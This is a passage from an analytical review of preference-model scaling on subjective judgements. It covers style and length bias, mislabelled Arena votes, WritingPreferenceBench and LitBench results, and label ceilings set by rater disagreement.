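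They tested four preference models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data. They also asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature, taking the majority of three judgements. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with being chosen by a preference model and −0.12 with being chosen by people.

This tests over-reliance on style more cleanly than the forum data, where a reply may be longer because its author put more into it. People didn't much like the exaggerated versions, but the models often chose them. Lists were a partial exception, because people liked them too and the models' choices were closer to theirs. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages across their preference models, so the results support the claim that models over-rely on style but don't show whether the 27B model did so less than the 2B model.

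*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests preference models on real Arena votes in which the voter's choice went against style. Five scalar preference models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters agreed with the voter on 20% to 51% of these pairs. Four of the five did worse than guessing, much as one would expect if they had learned to judge by length and little else.

These results don't suggest that adding parameters reliably reduces a model's dependence on style, though. The 3B version of the preference model GRM agreed with 36.2% of the votes and the 8B version with 34.1%. A 7B model based on Mistral scored lowest, at 20.3%, while a 1.7B model reached 22.9%. The models differ in training as well as size, and all are far smaller than 72B, so a benefit could still appear at larger sizes.

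Style bias can also be reduced without making the model larger. Liu and colleagues adjusted only the final linear layer of the Mistral-based model, and its agreement with voters who went against style rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. The network may already have contained information about quality that was not reflected in its score. However, because the test includes only votes that went against style, any correction that lowers the score of the more elaborate response will tend to do well on it, whether or not the model judges quality better.

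There is also evidence that a preference model can lose measured accuracy by giving less weight to length. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which Bu and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on length, either by balancing lengths in the training data or by having the model score length separately from the rest of the response. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

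A larger model that gave less weight to length would face the same penalty on a test set like PPE-Human. But some of those prompts may have needed a long answer, in which case the corrected models scored lower because they had become worse judges. The style-controlled WorldPM results have the same ambiguity.

### A wrong proof that won the vote

Wang and colleagues include some PPE-Human pairs where they think the voter's choice was questionable. In one, the task is to prove or disprove that, for whole numbers, if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d.

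The response that won the vote contains a faulty argument, based on absolute values, that the statement is true. The losing response gives two examples. The statement holds for a = 2, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 6, because 5 divides 10, but fails if d is changed to 9, because 5 does not divide 13. This counterexample disproves the statement, so the losing response is correct.

The WorldPM model gave the wrong proof a score of −1.84 and the correct disproof 0.76. The gap of 2.60 corresponds to a probability of 0.93 that the disproof is preferred. Because the label favours the wrong proof, the model's correct preference produces a loss of 2.67 on this pair, almost four times the loss from scoring both responses equally.

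This pair clearly shows a bad label, but it doesn't illustrate style bias well. The wrong proof is much shorter than the correct answer, so the voter can't have chosen it for its length. If the regression gives length a positive weight, as it would when raters generally prefer longer answers, that weight moves the prediction further towards the correct answer and increases the loss on this pair.

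The same is true of a second case, in which a user asked for a short script that copies a link's text when the user hovers over it and presses Alt+C. The winning script is brief but can't work because of how it looks for a page element. The losing script is longer and works, and the model scored it higher, at 1.42 to −0.66.

In both cases, the model favoured the correct response and the voter did not. A larger model might well agree with the voter less often on such pairs because it has more knowledge, and controlling for length and formatting would not correct the labels. Wang and colleagues picked out these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common such mistakes are. But they do show that voters' mistakes, as well as style, can hide an improvement.

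### Two accounts of subjective scaling

Wang and colleagues write in the abstract of the WorldPM paper that subjective metrics "do not demonstrate scaling trends", but in the results section that the 72B model's lead after style control "validates the benefits of model scaling in subjective tasks". The statements seem to conflict because they describe different comparisons.

The abstract describes the main results, which have no style control. In those results, loss on the subjective test sets doesn't keep falling as models get larger or train on more pairs. The statement in the results section is about which of two models does better after the regression accounts for style. A 72B model can beat a 7B model without there being a scaling trend, which would require the loss to fall in a regular way across several sizes. Style control also doesn't explain why the results stay flat with more training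 data, which Wang and colleagues call "an open question".

The documentation for the 72B model repeats the abstract's conclusion and adds a broader explanation. Qwen describes a subjective score as an average over many dimensions, some of which improve with scale while others get worse. Length is one dimension on which larger models may agree less with the raters, and there could be others, such as tone. If so, controlling for length and formatting would recover only part of the hidden improvement. That would help explain why the 72B model still trails on GPT-4's labels, but it also makes the view harder to test, because any remaining lack of improvement could be attributed to a dimension that nobody has measured.

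"Validates" is too strong a word for the size result, because the key comparison is between only two models, both from one family. Testing them on three sets of labels does not make three independent experiments, since a 72B model that happened to train well would tend to do better on all three. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

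After about 12.6 million pairs, the 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly, at the same time as a spike in the gradients, which determine how training changes the model. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned a better way to represent preferences. It is impossible to know from a single run whether this would happen again, or how much the final 72B results depend on it.

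The subjective results for the three forum-trained models appear as curves without error bars. The curves show which model is ahead, but not precisely by how much or whether the lead exceeds chance variation. Results from a fourth model between 7B and 72B would have helped, since a steady improvement across four models is less likely to happen by chance than one model beating another.

The paper does report accuracies for 7B and 72B models trained on smaller preference datasets, and these give the view mixed support. Among models trained only on HelpSteer2, the 72B model's lead on PPE-Human grew from 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points with style control, as one would expect if style had hidden the gain. Among models first trained on the forum data, the 72B models led by 1.7 to 2.9 points without style control and by 1.8 to 3.1 points with it, so most of their advantage was already visible without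 it.

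## The view that size does not help when only taste is left to judge

After style control, the 72B model in the WorldPM study predicted Chatbot Arena votes better than the 7B model, but perhaps only because it contained more knowledge. If knowledge is all that size adds, a larger model should lose its advantage when both responses are sound and one is just better written.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench to test preference models when only taste is left to judge. Most of the team came from ByteDance Seed, a research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and M-A-P, an open-source research community. Their results are the main evidence that size doesn't help with taste.

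### Building pairs without errors

WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, advertising, internet humour and functional documents such as cover letters. One prompt asks for a modern poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and now serves as a kitchen cupboard. The poem must open with the refrigerator's sound, smell and appearance, and present it as a guardian of family memories.

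More than 20 language models wrote the responses, with five samples per prompt. Automatic filters and human reviewers then screened out grammatical and factual errors and large differences in length. *Beyond Correctness* describes the remaining pairs as matched for correctness and length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of them and repeats that description.

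Eleven people with professional writing backgrounds trained for eight hours on the scoring guidelines, then scored the responses from 0 to 3. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

### Scores close to guessing

Ying and colleagues tested seven preference models and 14 general-purpose language models. They used the general-purpose models as zero-shot judges, asking each to compare two responses without first training it on preferences. The scalar preference models averaged 52.7% and the zero-shot judges 53.9%. The best generative preference model reached 81.8% on the English pairs.

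| Preference model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy on English pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 7B | 81.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 7B | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-14B | Generative | 14B | 62.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-7B | Generative | 7B | 56.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Scalar | 8B | 53.1 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Scalar | 27B | 46.8 |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 7B | 46.8 |

A model that guessed on all 1,200 English pairs would usually score between 47% and 53%. The 27B model had the lowest score in the table, slightly below that range. The 8B model from the same developer scored higher.

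Ying and colleagues conclude that preference models mainly learn to detect objective errors, so they fail once those errors are removed. They add that the scaling laws found elsewhere may not apply to subjective preferences. They also suggest that judging taste may require written reasoning, because all three generative models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and one of them far outperforms every other model.

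The scalar average is weaker evidence than it appears because it includes AceMath-7B, which NVIDIA built to judge mathematics. That model's failure on poems and adverts is little evidence about preference models in general. RM-Mistral-7B, an ordinary scalar model, scores well above chance.

### Whether only taste is left

The scoring guidelines suggest that many pairs differ in more than taste. A score of 3 means creative work of publishable quality, 2 means competent but predictable, 1 means formulaic or flawed, and 0 means incoherent or irrelevant. Annotators are also instructed to check whether a response obeys the prompt's explicit constraints, such as word count.

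The rejected responses in the English pairs have a mean score of 1.60 and a standard deviation of 0.55. If the scores are whole numbers, this implies that about 36% of them scored 1 or 0. For the Chinese pairs, with a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.57, the same calculation gives about 78%, including 11% that scored 0. Many of the choices are therefore between good writing and writing with recognisable faults. A model that had learned to detect faults should have done well on at least some of them.

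The models may have failed because they reward formatting that the annotators disliked. One example of formulaic writing in the guidelines is a response that starts every paragraph with a subheading. Preference models often reward that kind of formatting, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with lists. The screening for WritingPreferenceBench covered grammar, facts and length, but not formatting, so a model with the usual bias toward headers could lose points on these pairs even if it judged the writing well.

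The zero-shot judges' scores by genre also look more like a difference in preferences than like guessing. On Chinese fiction, all 14 judges agreed with the annotators more than half the time. On Chinese promotional writing, all 14 agreed less than half the time, and OpenAI's o3 agreed on only 28.0% of the pairs (about 33 of 118), far too few to be explained by guessing. The judges consistently preferred the adverts and speeches that the annotators had rated lower. Averaging the two genres brings the score back towards 50%, which makes the judges look as if they had no preference.

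Length isn't well controlled either. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, a gap of 610 words. In Chinese the gap is 415 words. The English medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words, and the preferred responses vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones (a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593), so a minority of very long preferred responses probably accounts for much of the gap.

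These averages don't show how often the longer response won. If it usually did, style may have hidden a gain from model size in WritingPreferenceBench too.

### Genres with eleven pairs

Ying and colleagues also report that the same model can score well in one genre and badly in another, from 18.2% to 81.8%. They take this as a sign that the models have memorised habits specific to each genre instead of learning what makes writing good.

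The most extreme scores come from very few pairs. Every judge's score on Chinese poetry is a multiple of 1/11, so this genre probably has 11 pairs, and scores of 18.2% and 81.8% would be 2 and 9 correct answers. If 21 models all guessed on 11 pairs, on average one or two would score at least that far from 50%. The percentages for Chinese scripts also fit 11 pairs, while those for English scripts fit about 23 and those for English poetry about 25.

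Some of the variation is real, however. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.2% of fiction pairs but only 44.9% of promotional pairs. These percentages are consistent with about 172 fiction pairs and 118 promotional pairs, and with samples of that size, chance would almost never produce so large a difference.

### Size within one family of models

Skywork-Gemma-27B is the only preference model in the comparison with more than 14 billion parameters, so the claim that size doesn't help depends heavily on it. Its English results may be wrong. They match AceMath-7B's in every cell of the results table except one genre score. Two unrelated models would almost certainly not agree so closely, so one row is probably a copying error.

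*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same scores as the original for the Skywork model, but it probably reused the published numbers, because its scores for Claude, Gemini and o4-mini also match to the decimal. There is no doubt about the 27B model's Chinese score of 51.2%, which is no better than guessing.

Even with correct numbers, comparing the 8B and 27B Skywork models would not isolate the effect of size, because the 8B model is built on Llama and the 27B on Gemma. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of models matters. They froze each preference model and trained a small classifier on its internal representations of responses to test whether these contained information about six qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

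UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B both averaged 74.4% on the easier version of this test, which suggests that size makes no difference, but the two GPM models scored 74.6% at 2B and 79.6% at 8B. Most of that improvement came from recognising harmful responses, where accuracy rose from 74.0% to 90.9%. Accuracy on coherence, complexity and verbosity barely changed. The two GPM models also have different base models, so comparing them is only slightly fairer than comparing UltraRM-13B with RM-Gemma-2B.

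WritingPreferenceBench includes several model families with both a smaller or cheaper model and a more capable one. In four of the five families below, the more capable model did better in both languages.

| Family | Models compared | English accuracy (%) | Chinese accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek | 7B, then 14B | 56.8, then 62.5 | 50.3, then 62.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 | Lite, then Pro | 53.7, then 68.7 | 51.5, then 62.5 |
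| Gemini 2.5 | Flash, then Pro | 57.5, then 65.7 | 52.2, then 62.7 |
| Claude 4, with reasoning | Sonnet, then Opus | 55.7, then 61.0 | 52.8, then 56.0 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini, then o3 | 56.6, then 48.1 | 43.5, then 42.0 |

Only the first row gives parameter counts. The commercial models may differ in training as much as in size, and OpenAI's pair shows the opposite result. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that more capable models are no better at judging creative writing. The pattern is obscured when models from different families are compared. For example, Qwen-3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, got only 46.4% of the English pairs right, while a different 7B model easily beats RM-R1-DeepSeek-14B.

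The improvements within families don't settle whether larger models have better taste. Since many of the rejected responses are formulaic or flawed, a stronger model might just notice more of the flaws.

RM-R1 models at three sizes had similarly mixed results on HelpSteer3, a successor to the HelpSteer2 preference dataset. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* reports that the versions based on Qwen scored 65.2% at 7B, 74.8% at 14B and 72.9% at 32B. The versions based on DeepSeek scored 62.6%, 74.6% and 75.6% at the same sizes. Scores rose sharply from 7B to 14B but changed little from 14B to 32B. HelpSteer3 isn't restricted to error-free creative writing, though, so the improvement from 7B to 14B could come from knowledge.

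### The case for written reasoning

The claim that written reasoning matters more than size depends mostly on RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 81.8%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* reports 59.8% for the same model on WritingPreferenceBench, which is 22 points lower. A general difference in how the two teams ran the benchmark is unlikely to explain the gap, because the same paper reports 57.4% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-7B, close to the original 56.8%. Sampling error of about three points in each score can't explain it either.

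The order of the responses might explain some of the gap. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* reports that on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% with the responses in one fixed order and 69.9% with the order reversed. Another reasoning model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% and 29.6% in the two orders on a different test. If the better response usually comes first, a judge that favours the first response will look much more accurate than it is. But the order effect for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B was smaller on the other five tests, and even a 12-point effect would leave ten points of the gap unexplained.

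If the lower figure is right, the advantage of written reasoning disappears, because RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B would score slightly below RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning. Rubric-ARM, the best model in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning*, writes its own criteria and then judges both responses against them. It scored 63.2%, compared with 62.6% for RM-Mistral-7B.

The zero-shot judges' results don't support the claim either. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between a judge's use of reasoning and its accuracy. The best judge on the English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro, has no special reasoning mode and scored 68.7%, while o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored 48.1%. Ying and colleagues say that explicit reasoning is "no panacea", although their abstract presents it as a likely requirement.

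### Training on story preferences

A fairer comparison would train scalar and generative models on the same creative-writing preferences. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) did this with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users reply to prompts with short stories and readers vote for the ones they like.

Each pair consists of two stories written for the same prompt, with the one that had clearly more upvotes labelled as preferred. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and the preferred story had to be the newer one, so it could not have won by collecting votes for longer. This produced 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

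The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of the initial pairs. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often at each size of length gap. This makes length useless as a clue but, unlike matching lengths within each pair, keeps pairs whose stories differ greatly in length. A 1B scalar model trained on 1.03 million unbalanced pairs strongly preferred longer stories and levelled off at 70% accuracy on the balanced test set, below the same model trained on the much smaller balanced training set.

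LitBench is less strict about errors than WritingPreferenceBench. In one pair, the prompt asks for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo and washes her hair. The loser, about God and Satan, has a garbled first sentence. But when Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that winners tended to have a surprise or a good joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. Mistakes did not usually separate the two.

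The best scalar model, built on an 8B version of Llama, agreed with the Reddit votes on 78% of the test pairs after training. A generative model that gave only its answer also reached 78%. The strongest zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and Llama-3.1-8B without preference training reached 58%.

An 8B model did well once it had been trained on the kind of preference the test measures, which is strong evidence against the idea that scalar preference models can't learn taste. The scalar models that did badly on WritingPreferenceBench had been trained for other purposes, so their scores may have had more to do with their training data than with their design or size.

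Written reasoning lowered accuracy. Generative models that explained their choice before giving it reached 72% in the main comparison, and models without reasoning did better on the same data. Reasoning therefore isn't necessary for judging stories. The reasoning models had learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which agreed with only 70% of the Reddit votes when used as a judge. Poor examples may explain part of the drop, and a model trained to reason another way might do better.

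Fein and colleagues also varied the size of the trained models, from 1B or 1.5B up to 7B or 8B in the Llama and Qwen families:

- Generative models that gave only an answer did not improve significantly with size.
- Generative models with written reasoning started lower and rose steadily to 74%.
- Scalar models varied with the choice of base model, particularly at 3B and below.
- Zero-shot judges improved meaningfully with size.

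The best evidence for the view that size doesn't help with taste is that answer-only models did not improve as they got larger. They were trained on the same pairs and tested on stories where length gives no advantage. But the models that reasoned did improve with size, so the effect of size depends on whether a model reasons. The largest model compared was also only 8B, far smaller than the largest in the WorldPM study.

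Zero-shot judges aren't trained on the Reddit votes, so they rely on what they already learned about stories. A larger judge probably starts with a better idea of what readers enjoy, while a small model can learn the forum's preferences from the 43,827 training pairs. If so, size would help less as relevant training data grew. LitBench can't confirm this explanation because it compared model sizes using only one training set.

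The models also did not generalize well to other readers' preferences. In the 2026 conference version of *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues tested their best model on five other sets of writing preferences, most of them based on edited or AI-written text. It scored between 47% and 67%, including 54% on 1,959 pairs from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the stories that the scalar model ranked highest and lowest. People chose the highest-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. A larger model trained on the same upvotes would have the same problem, because neither the upvotes nor the prompt indicates whose taste the next test will measure.

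## The view that disagreement between people sets the limit

A reader who wants a two-line answer and a reader who wants a full explanation can choose differently between the same two responses. A scalar preference model gives each response one score, so it can't match both preferences. Extra parameters don't help if nothing in the prompt or the responses indicates which reader is asking. On this view, larger models stop improving on subjective test sets because the people who labelled the pairs disagree.

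### Deriving the label ceiling

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and the test label comes from one rater picked at random. A model that chooses A matches the label with probability p, and a model that chooses B matches it with probability 1 − p. The best possible accuracy on that pair is therefore

max(p, 1 − p).

Averaging this over all pairs gives the label ceiling of the test set.

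Test loss has a floor for the same reason. If the model gives A a probability of q, its expected loss on the pair is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. The model's loss is lowest when it predicts the exact split between raters. That lowest loss is the entropy of p, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.69 when raters split evenly.

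If people split 95/5 on half the pairs in a test set and 60/40 on the other half, the label ceiling is the average of 95% and 60%, or 77.5%, and the lowest possible loss is the average of 0.20 and 0.67, or about 0.44. A model with 77% accuracy on this set is within half a percentage point of the ceiling, even though it disagrees with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs.

Disagreement also makes improvements look smaller before a model reaches the ceiling. If a model picks the majority's choice on a share m of the pairs, and every pair has the same split, its accuracy is

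mp + (1 − m)(1 − p).

Any increase in m therefore raises accuracy by 2p − 1 times that increase. When a model improves from finding the majority's choice 80% of the time to 90%, its accuracy rises nine points on 95/5 pairs, from 77% to 86%, but only two points on 60/40 pairs, from 56% to 58%.

Suppose that 60% of readers always want the shorter of two sound answers and 40% always want the more detailed one. A model that scores answers the same way for all readers does best by always favouring the shorter one, which gives 60% accuracy. If the input also identifies which kind of reader is asking, the same model can reach 100% on the same responses and votes.

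A ceiling therefore depends on the model's input as well as on the labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies how people label emotions in text, states that its ceiling applies to any model that predicts labels from the same input and for the same population of annotators.

When a prompt has more than two responses, a model that gives each response a single score may not reach the ceiling. Suppose one reader ranks three poems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the ceiling is 67% on each pair. But no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The scores can agree with the majority on at most two of the three pairs, which limits average accuracy to 56%. A generative judge that compares two poems at a time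 could reach 67%.

### Noise, conflict and mismatch

Disagreement in the labels can come from random choices, real differences between people, or differences between those who labelled the training pairs and those who labelled the test pairs. Each source implies a different result as models grow.

Random labelling happens when people click carelessly or can't tell which response they prefer. It puts a ceiling on accuracy, which larger models approach before levelling off. Information about the rater doesn't help, because the same person might choose differently if they saw the pair again.

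Disagreement between people also produces a plateau, but in this case each person's preference is stable. A model that learns who is asking can exceed that plateau, as in the example of short and detailed answers.

When training and test raters have different preferences, a model that gets better at predicting the training raters can get worse at predicting the test raters. Suppose 70% of forum voters prefer the shorter of two sound answers, but 40% of Chatbot Arena visitors do. A model trained on the forum votes starts by giving the shorter answer a probability of 0.5, moves to 0.6 and finally learns the forum's 0.7. Its loss on forum votes falls from 0.69 to 0.63 and then 0.61, while its loss on Arena votes rises from 0.69 to 0.75 and then 0.87.

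| Source of disagreement | Test loss as models grow | Effect of telling the model who is asking | If the same person judges the pair again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | Falls, then levels off | None | The choice may change |
| Conflict between people | Falls, then levels off | Loss falls further | The choice stays the same |
| Different training and test raters | Can rise | Helps if the training data included similar raters | The choice stays the same |

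A test set can contain all of these at once. In the WorldPM study, losses on the subjective sets levelled off quickly and sometimes rose with more forum data. A ceiling set by disagreement can explain why losses levelled off, but not why they rose. The rise could come from mismatch or from growing overconfidence.

### What a pooled score represents

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes noise from conflict in its description of the standard training setup. Each annotator has their own utility for each response, meaning how much they value it, and conflict is the difference between annotators' utilities. Noise is a random term added at the moment of choice, with a form that makes each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then pools everyone's choices and fits one score to them.

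The pooled score can differ from what people value on average. Suppose one reader values response A above B by 4 units, while two other readers each value B above A by 1.5 units. Under the sigmoid formula, the first reader chooses A 98% of the time and the other two each choose it 18% of the time. Overall, A wins 45% of the choices, so the pooled score puts B slightly ahead. But A has the higher total value, because the first reader gains 4 units from it and the other two lose a total of 3. A larger model could predict the 45% more precisely, but it would still rank B first.

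*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this kind of missing information "hidden context". It covers anything that affects an annotator's judgement but isn't in the preference model's input, and it can include who the annotator is. Ordinary preference learning assumes there is no hidden context, and can produce strange or undesirable results when there is.

The proposed remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. A detailed answer that some readers love and others dislike would get a wide distribution, and an answer that everyone finds acceptable would get a narrow one. The width shows developers where people disagree, which a single score hides. It also helps reveal hidden context, and developers can use it to avoid responses that some people would value very little. However, it doesn't raise the maximum accuracy of predicting an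 unknown person's vote.

### How much raters disagree

Nobody can calculate the ceiling of PPE-Human from its votes, because measuring disagreement requires several people to judge the same pair, and each pair has only one vote. One vote isn't enough to distinguish a pair that would split people 95/5 from one that would split them 60/40.

In the datasets with more than one rater, raters seem to disagree a lot. On HelpSteer2, annotator agreement was only 0.47 in the first round, before NVIDIA's team discarded inconsistent ratings.

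*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why annotators disagree in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, another preference dataset with several annotators per pair. The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset. To check that they could apply the list consistently, three of them independently classified 50 new disagreements from each. Annotators disagreed about how long a response should be, how it should be organised, what background and goals it should assume, whether refusing a request was right, and which of two refusals was better. Some disagreements were a matter of personal taste.

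Many of these disagreements look more like conflicting preferences than noise. A person who dislikes bullet points may dislike them every time. But researchers classified the disagreements by reading the pairs, and only repeated judgements from the same annotators would show how stable their choices are.

Annotators favour longer responses on average, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The style-control regression adjusts only for the average preference, so these disagreements still limit accuracy afterwards.

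It is hard to estimate a ceiling from a small panel. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair. On average, 74.1% of the panel sided with the majority, and *TASTE* uses this figure as a ceiling. But if all five raters chose at random, the majority would still average 69% of the panel, because five votes can't split more evenly than three to two.

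If every TASTE pair had the same underlying split, an average majority of 74.1% would correspond to a split of about 69/31. The ceiling for predicting one new designer's choice would then be about 69%, five points below the panel figure. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* reduces this problem by estimating the ceiling from one group of annotators and testing models against another. It treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of error, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance.

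Collecting more votes per pair also raises the ceiling, because a majority vote is easier to predict than one person's vote. With three voters, the more popular response wins 65% of the time on a 60/40 pair and 99% of the time on a 95/5 pair, so the ceiling of the mixed test set above would rise from 77.5% to about 82%. HelpSteer2 combines at least three ratings of each response, so its ceiling should be higher than PPE-Human's if the pairs are otherwise similar.

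### Gains and losses that cancel out

Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum-trained models' judgments differ from the test raters' on some aspects of quality. People comparing two responses may weigh usefulness, relevance and conciseness differently. They can also interpret the same quality differently, so two people who both want the more useful response may pick different ones. A preference model that has become better at judging usefulness but also favours brevity may score no higher on a test whose raters like detail. Qwen gives the same explanation in the 72B model's documentation.

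HelpSteer2 offers some evidence because it has separate ratings for complexity, verbosity and helpfulness, and the forum-trained models' losses on the first two rose with training. However, complexity and verbosity both correlate closely with length, so they may be almost the same dimension. Helpfulness, correctness and coherence also correlate with one another. The five ratings therefore provide evidence for two competing dimensions at most. Wang and colleagues mention emotional preferences and cultural tendencies as other possibilities but didn't measure either.

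Cancelling dimensions would be a form of mismatch rather than a ceiling, because the model is learning to value something that the test raters don't. A model trained on the right raters could avoid the losses. If this explanation is correct, a test with separate labels for each dimension should show some curves improving and others getting worse.

This account's weakness is that it works only if the gains and losses are about equal. Before style control, the 7B and 72B models had similar test losses on three test sets with very different raters. For the gains and losses to balance on all three would be a coincidence unless something linked the sets. Length could link the Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, where style control made a substantial difference, but not HelpSteer2, where it made little difference.

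Wang and colleagues conclude that better ways of collecting labels and modelling preferences would improve performance on subjective tasks more than additional forum data would.

### Training on the pairs a larger model rejected

Wang and colleagues suspected that many of the forum votes were noise and tried discarding pairs on which an existing 72B preference model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, disagreed with the voters. To see what this filter removed, they grouped the StackExchange pairs by how strongly the model agreed or disagreed with the voters, and trained on each group separately.

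| Score of the voters' choice minus score of the other reply | PPE-Human accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on PPE's objective sets (%) | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 10.0 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 85.4 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 84.5 |
| −1.6 to 0 | 38.1 | 36.0 | 20.3 |
| −10.0 to −1.6 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 15.8 |

The model trained on the discarded pairs did worse than chance. It scored 38.1% on PPE-Human, so reversing all its choices would give 61.9%, close to the scores of the models trained on pairs the filter would keep. Wang and colleagues infer that the discarded votes also reflect real human preferences, which point in the opposite direction. They argue that researchers should treat such contradictions as genuine preferences instead of noise.

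But the filter partly guarantees this result, because every pair it discards has a label opposite to the 72B model's verdict. If the forum votes were random, about half would still match the 72B model's verdicts, and the filter would discard the rest. A model trained on the discarded pairs would then learn the reverse of the 72B model's preferences, even though the forum voters had expressed no preference.

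The objective results also suggest that the filter is responsible. Models trained on the discarded pairs scored 35% to 36% on questions with verifiable answers, so they systematically favoured wrong answers. Forum users with unusual tastes might prefer longer or blunter replies, but they would be unlikely to prefer incorrect ones so consistently. Reversing a competent judge's verdicts would produce this effect.

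Collecting new votes on the discarded pairs would be a better test. If new forum users also disagreed with the 72B model, the original votes probably reflected a real preference. If they split evenly or agreed with the model, many of the original votes were probably noise.

Filtering still helped little when it was used as intended with more data. In a run with 2 million StackExchange pairs, training on the unfiltered data gave 63.1% on PPE-Human. Filtering with Qwen's 72B model, a 70B model called Athene, or both gave 63.1% to 63.7%. This doesn't show that the votes were reliable, because random errors in training labels do limited damage when there are enough pairs. If 20% of votes flip at random, a 90/10 preference looks like 74/26, so the model can still learn which reply is more popular.

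Random errors in test labels lower the highest accuracy a model can reach, no matter how many pairs the test contains, and better training can't raise that limit.

### When the model knows who is asking

If disagreement between people sets the limit, accuracy should rise when the model has information about the rater. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions from users interested in the arts, lifestyle or society. Each question comes with the user's earlier posts and a rubric of about five things the user wants from the answer.

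The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote two responses to each question, one that satisfied the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. In one case, the user had a problem at work and the rubric included communicating with a supervisor. The preferred response recommended a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected one focused on technical matters.

Ma and colleagues tested most preference models without the rubric or the user's history. These are the averages across the three subject areas for families with more than one size:

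| Family | Type | Parameters | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Scalar | 1B, 3B, 8B | 66.9, 66.8, 68.5 |
| InternLM2 | Scalar | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | 54.4, 70.9, 65.9 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5 | Generative | 7B, 14B | 67.4, 67.8 |
| R3 | Generative | 4B, 8B, 14B | 65.9, 68.1, 69.6 |
| mR3 | Generative | 4B, 8B, 14B | 65.7, 66.0, 63.8 |

Larger models don't have a consistent advantage. R3 improves with both increases in size and RM-R1 barely changes, while the largest InternLM2 and mR3 models do worse than the next size down. Each result has a margin of error of about three points in each subject area, so small differences mean little. The results also aren't entirely consistent, since a separate check in the same paper gives the 8B Skywork model an average of 62.0% on the original responses, which would put it below the 1B model.

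The conflict explanation predicts the lack of a size trend when the model knows nothing about the user. All but one of the models still do much better than guessing, probably because the rubrics overlap with ordinary good advice. For example, most people with a problem at work would benefit from talking to their supervisor. The rejected responses are also slightly worse in general, with human helpfulness ratings between 4.30 and 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred ones.

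Without user information, Gemini-3-Flash was the best model, scoring between 72.4% and 75.9%. With the user's rubric and history, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. The conflict explanation predicts this rise, but the benchmark's design makes it almost inevitable. The same model had written the responses to satisfy or avoid that rubric, and the users never chose between them. The result shows that the rubrics identify the intended response, but it doesn't show that real users' votes would become this predictable.

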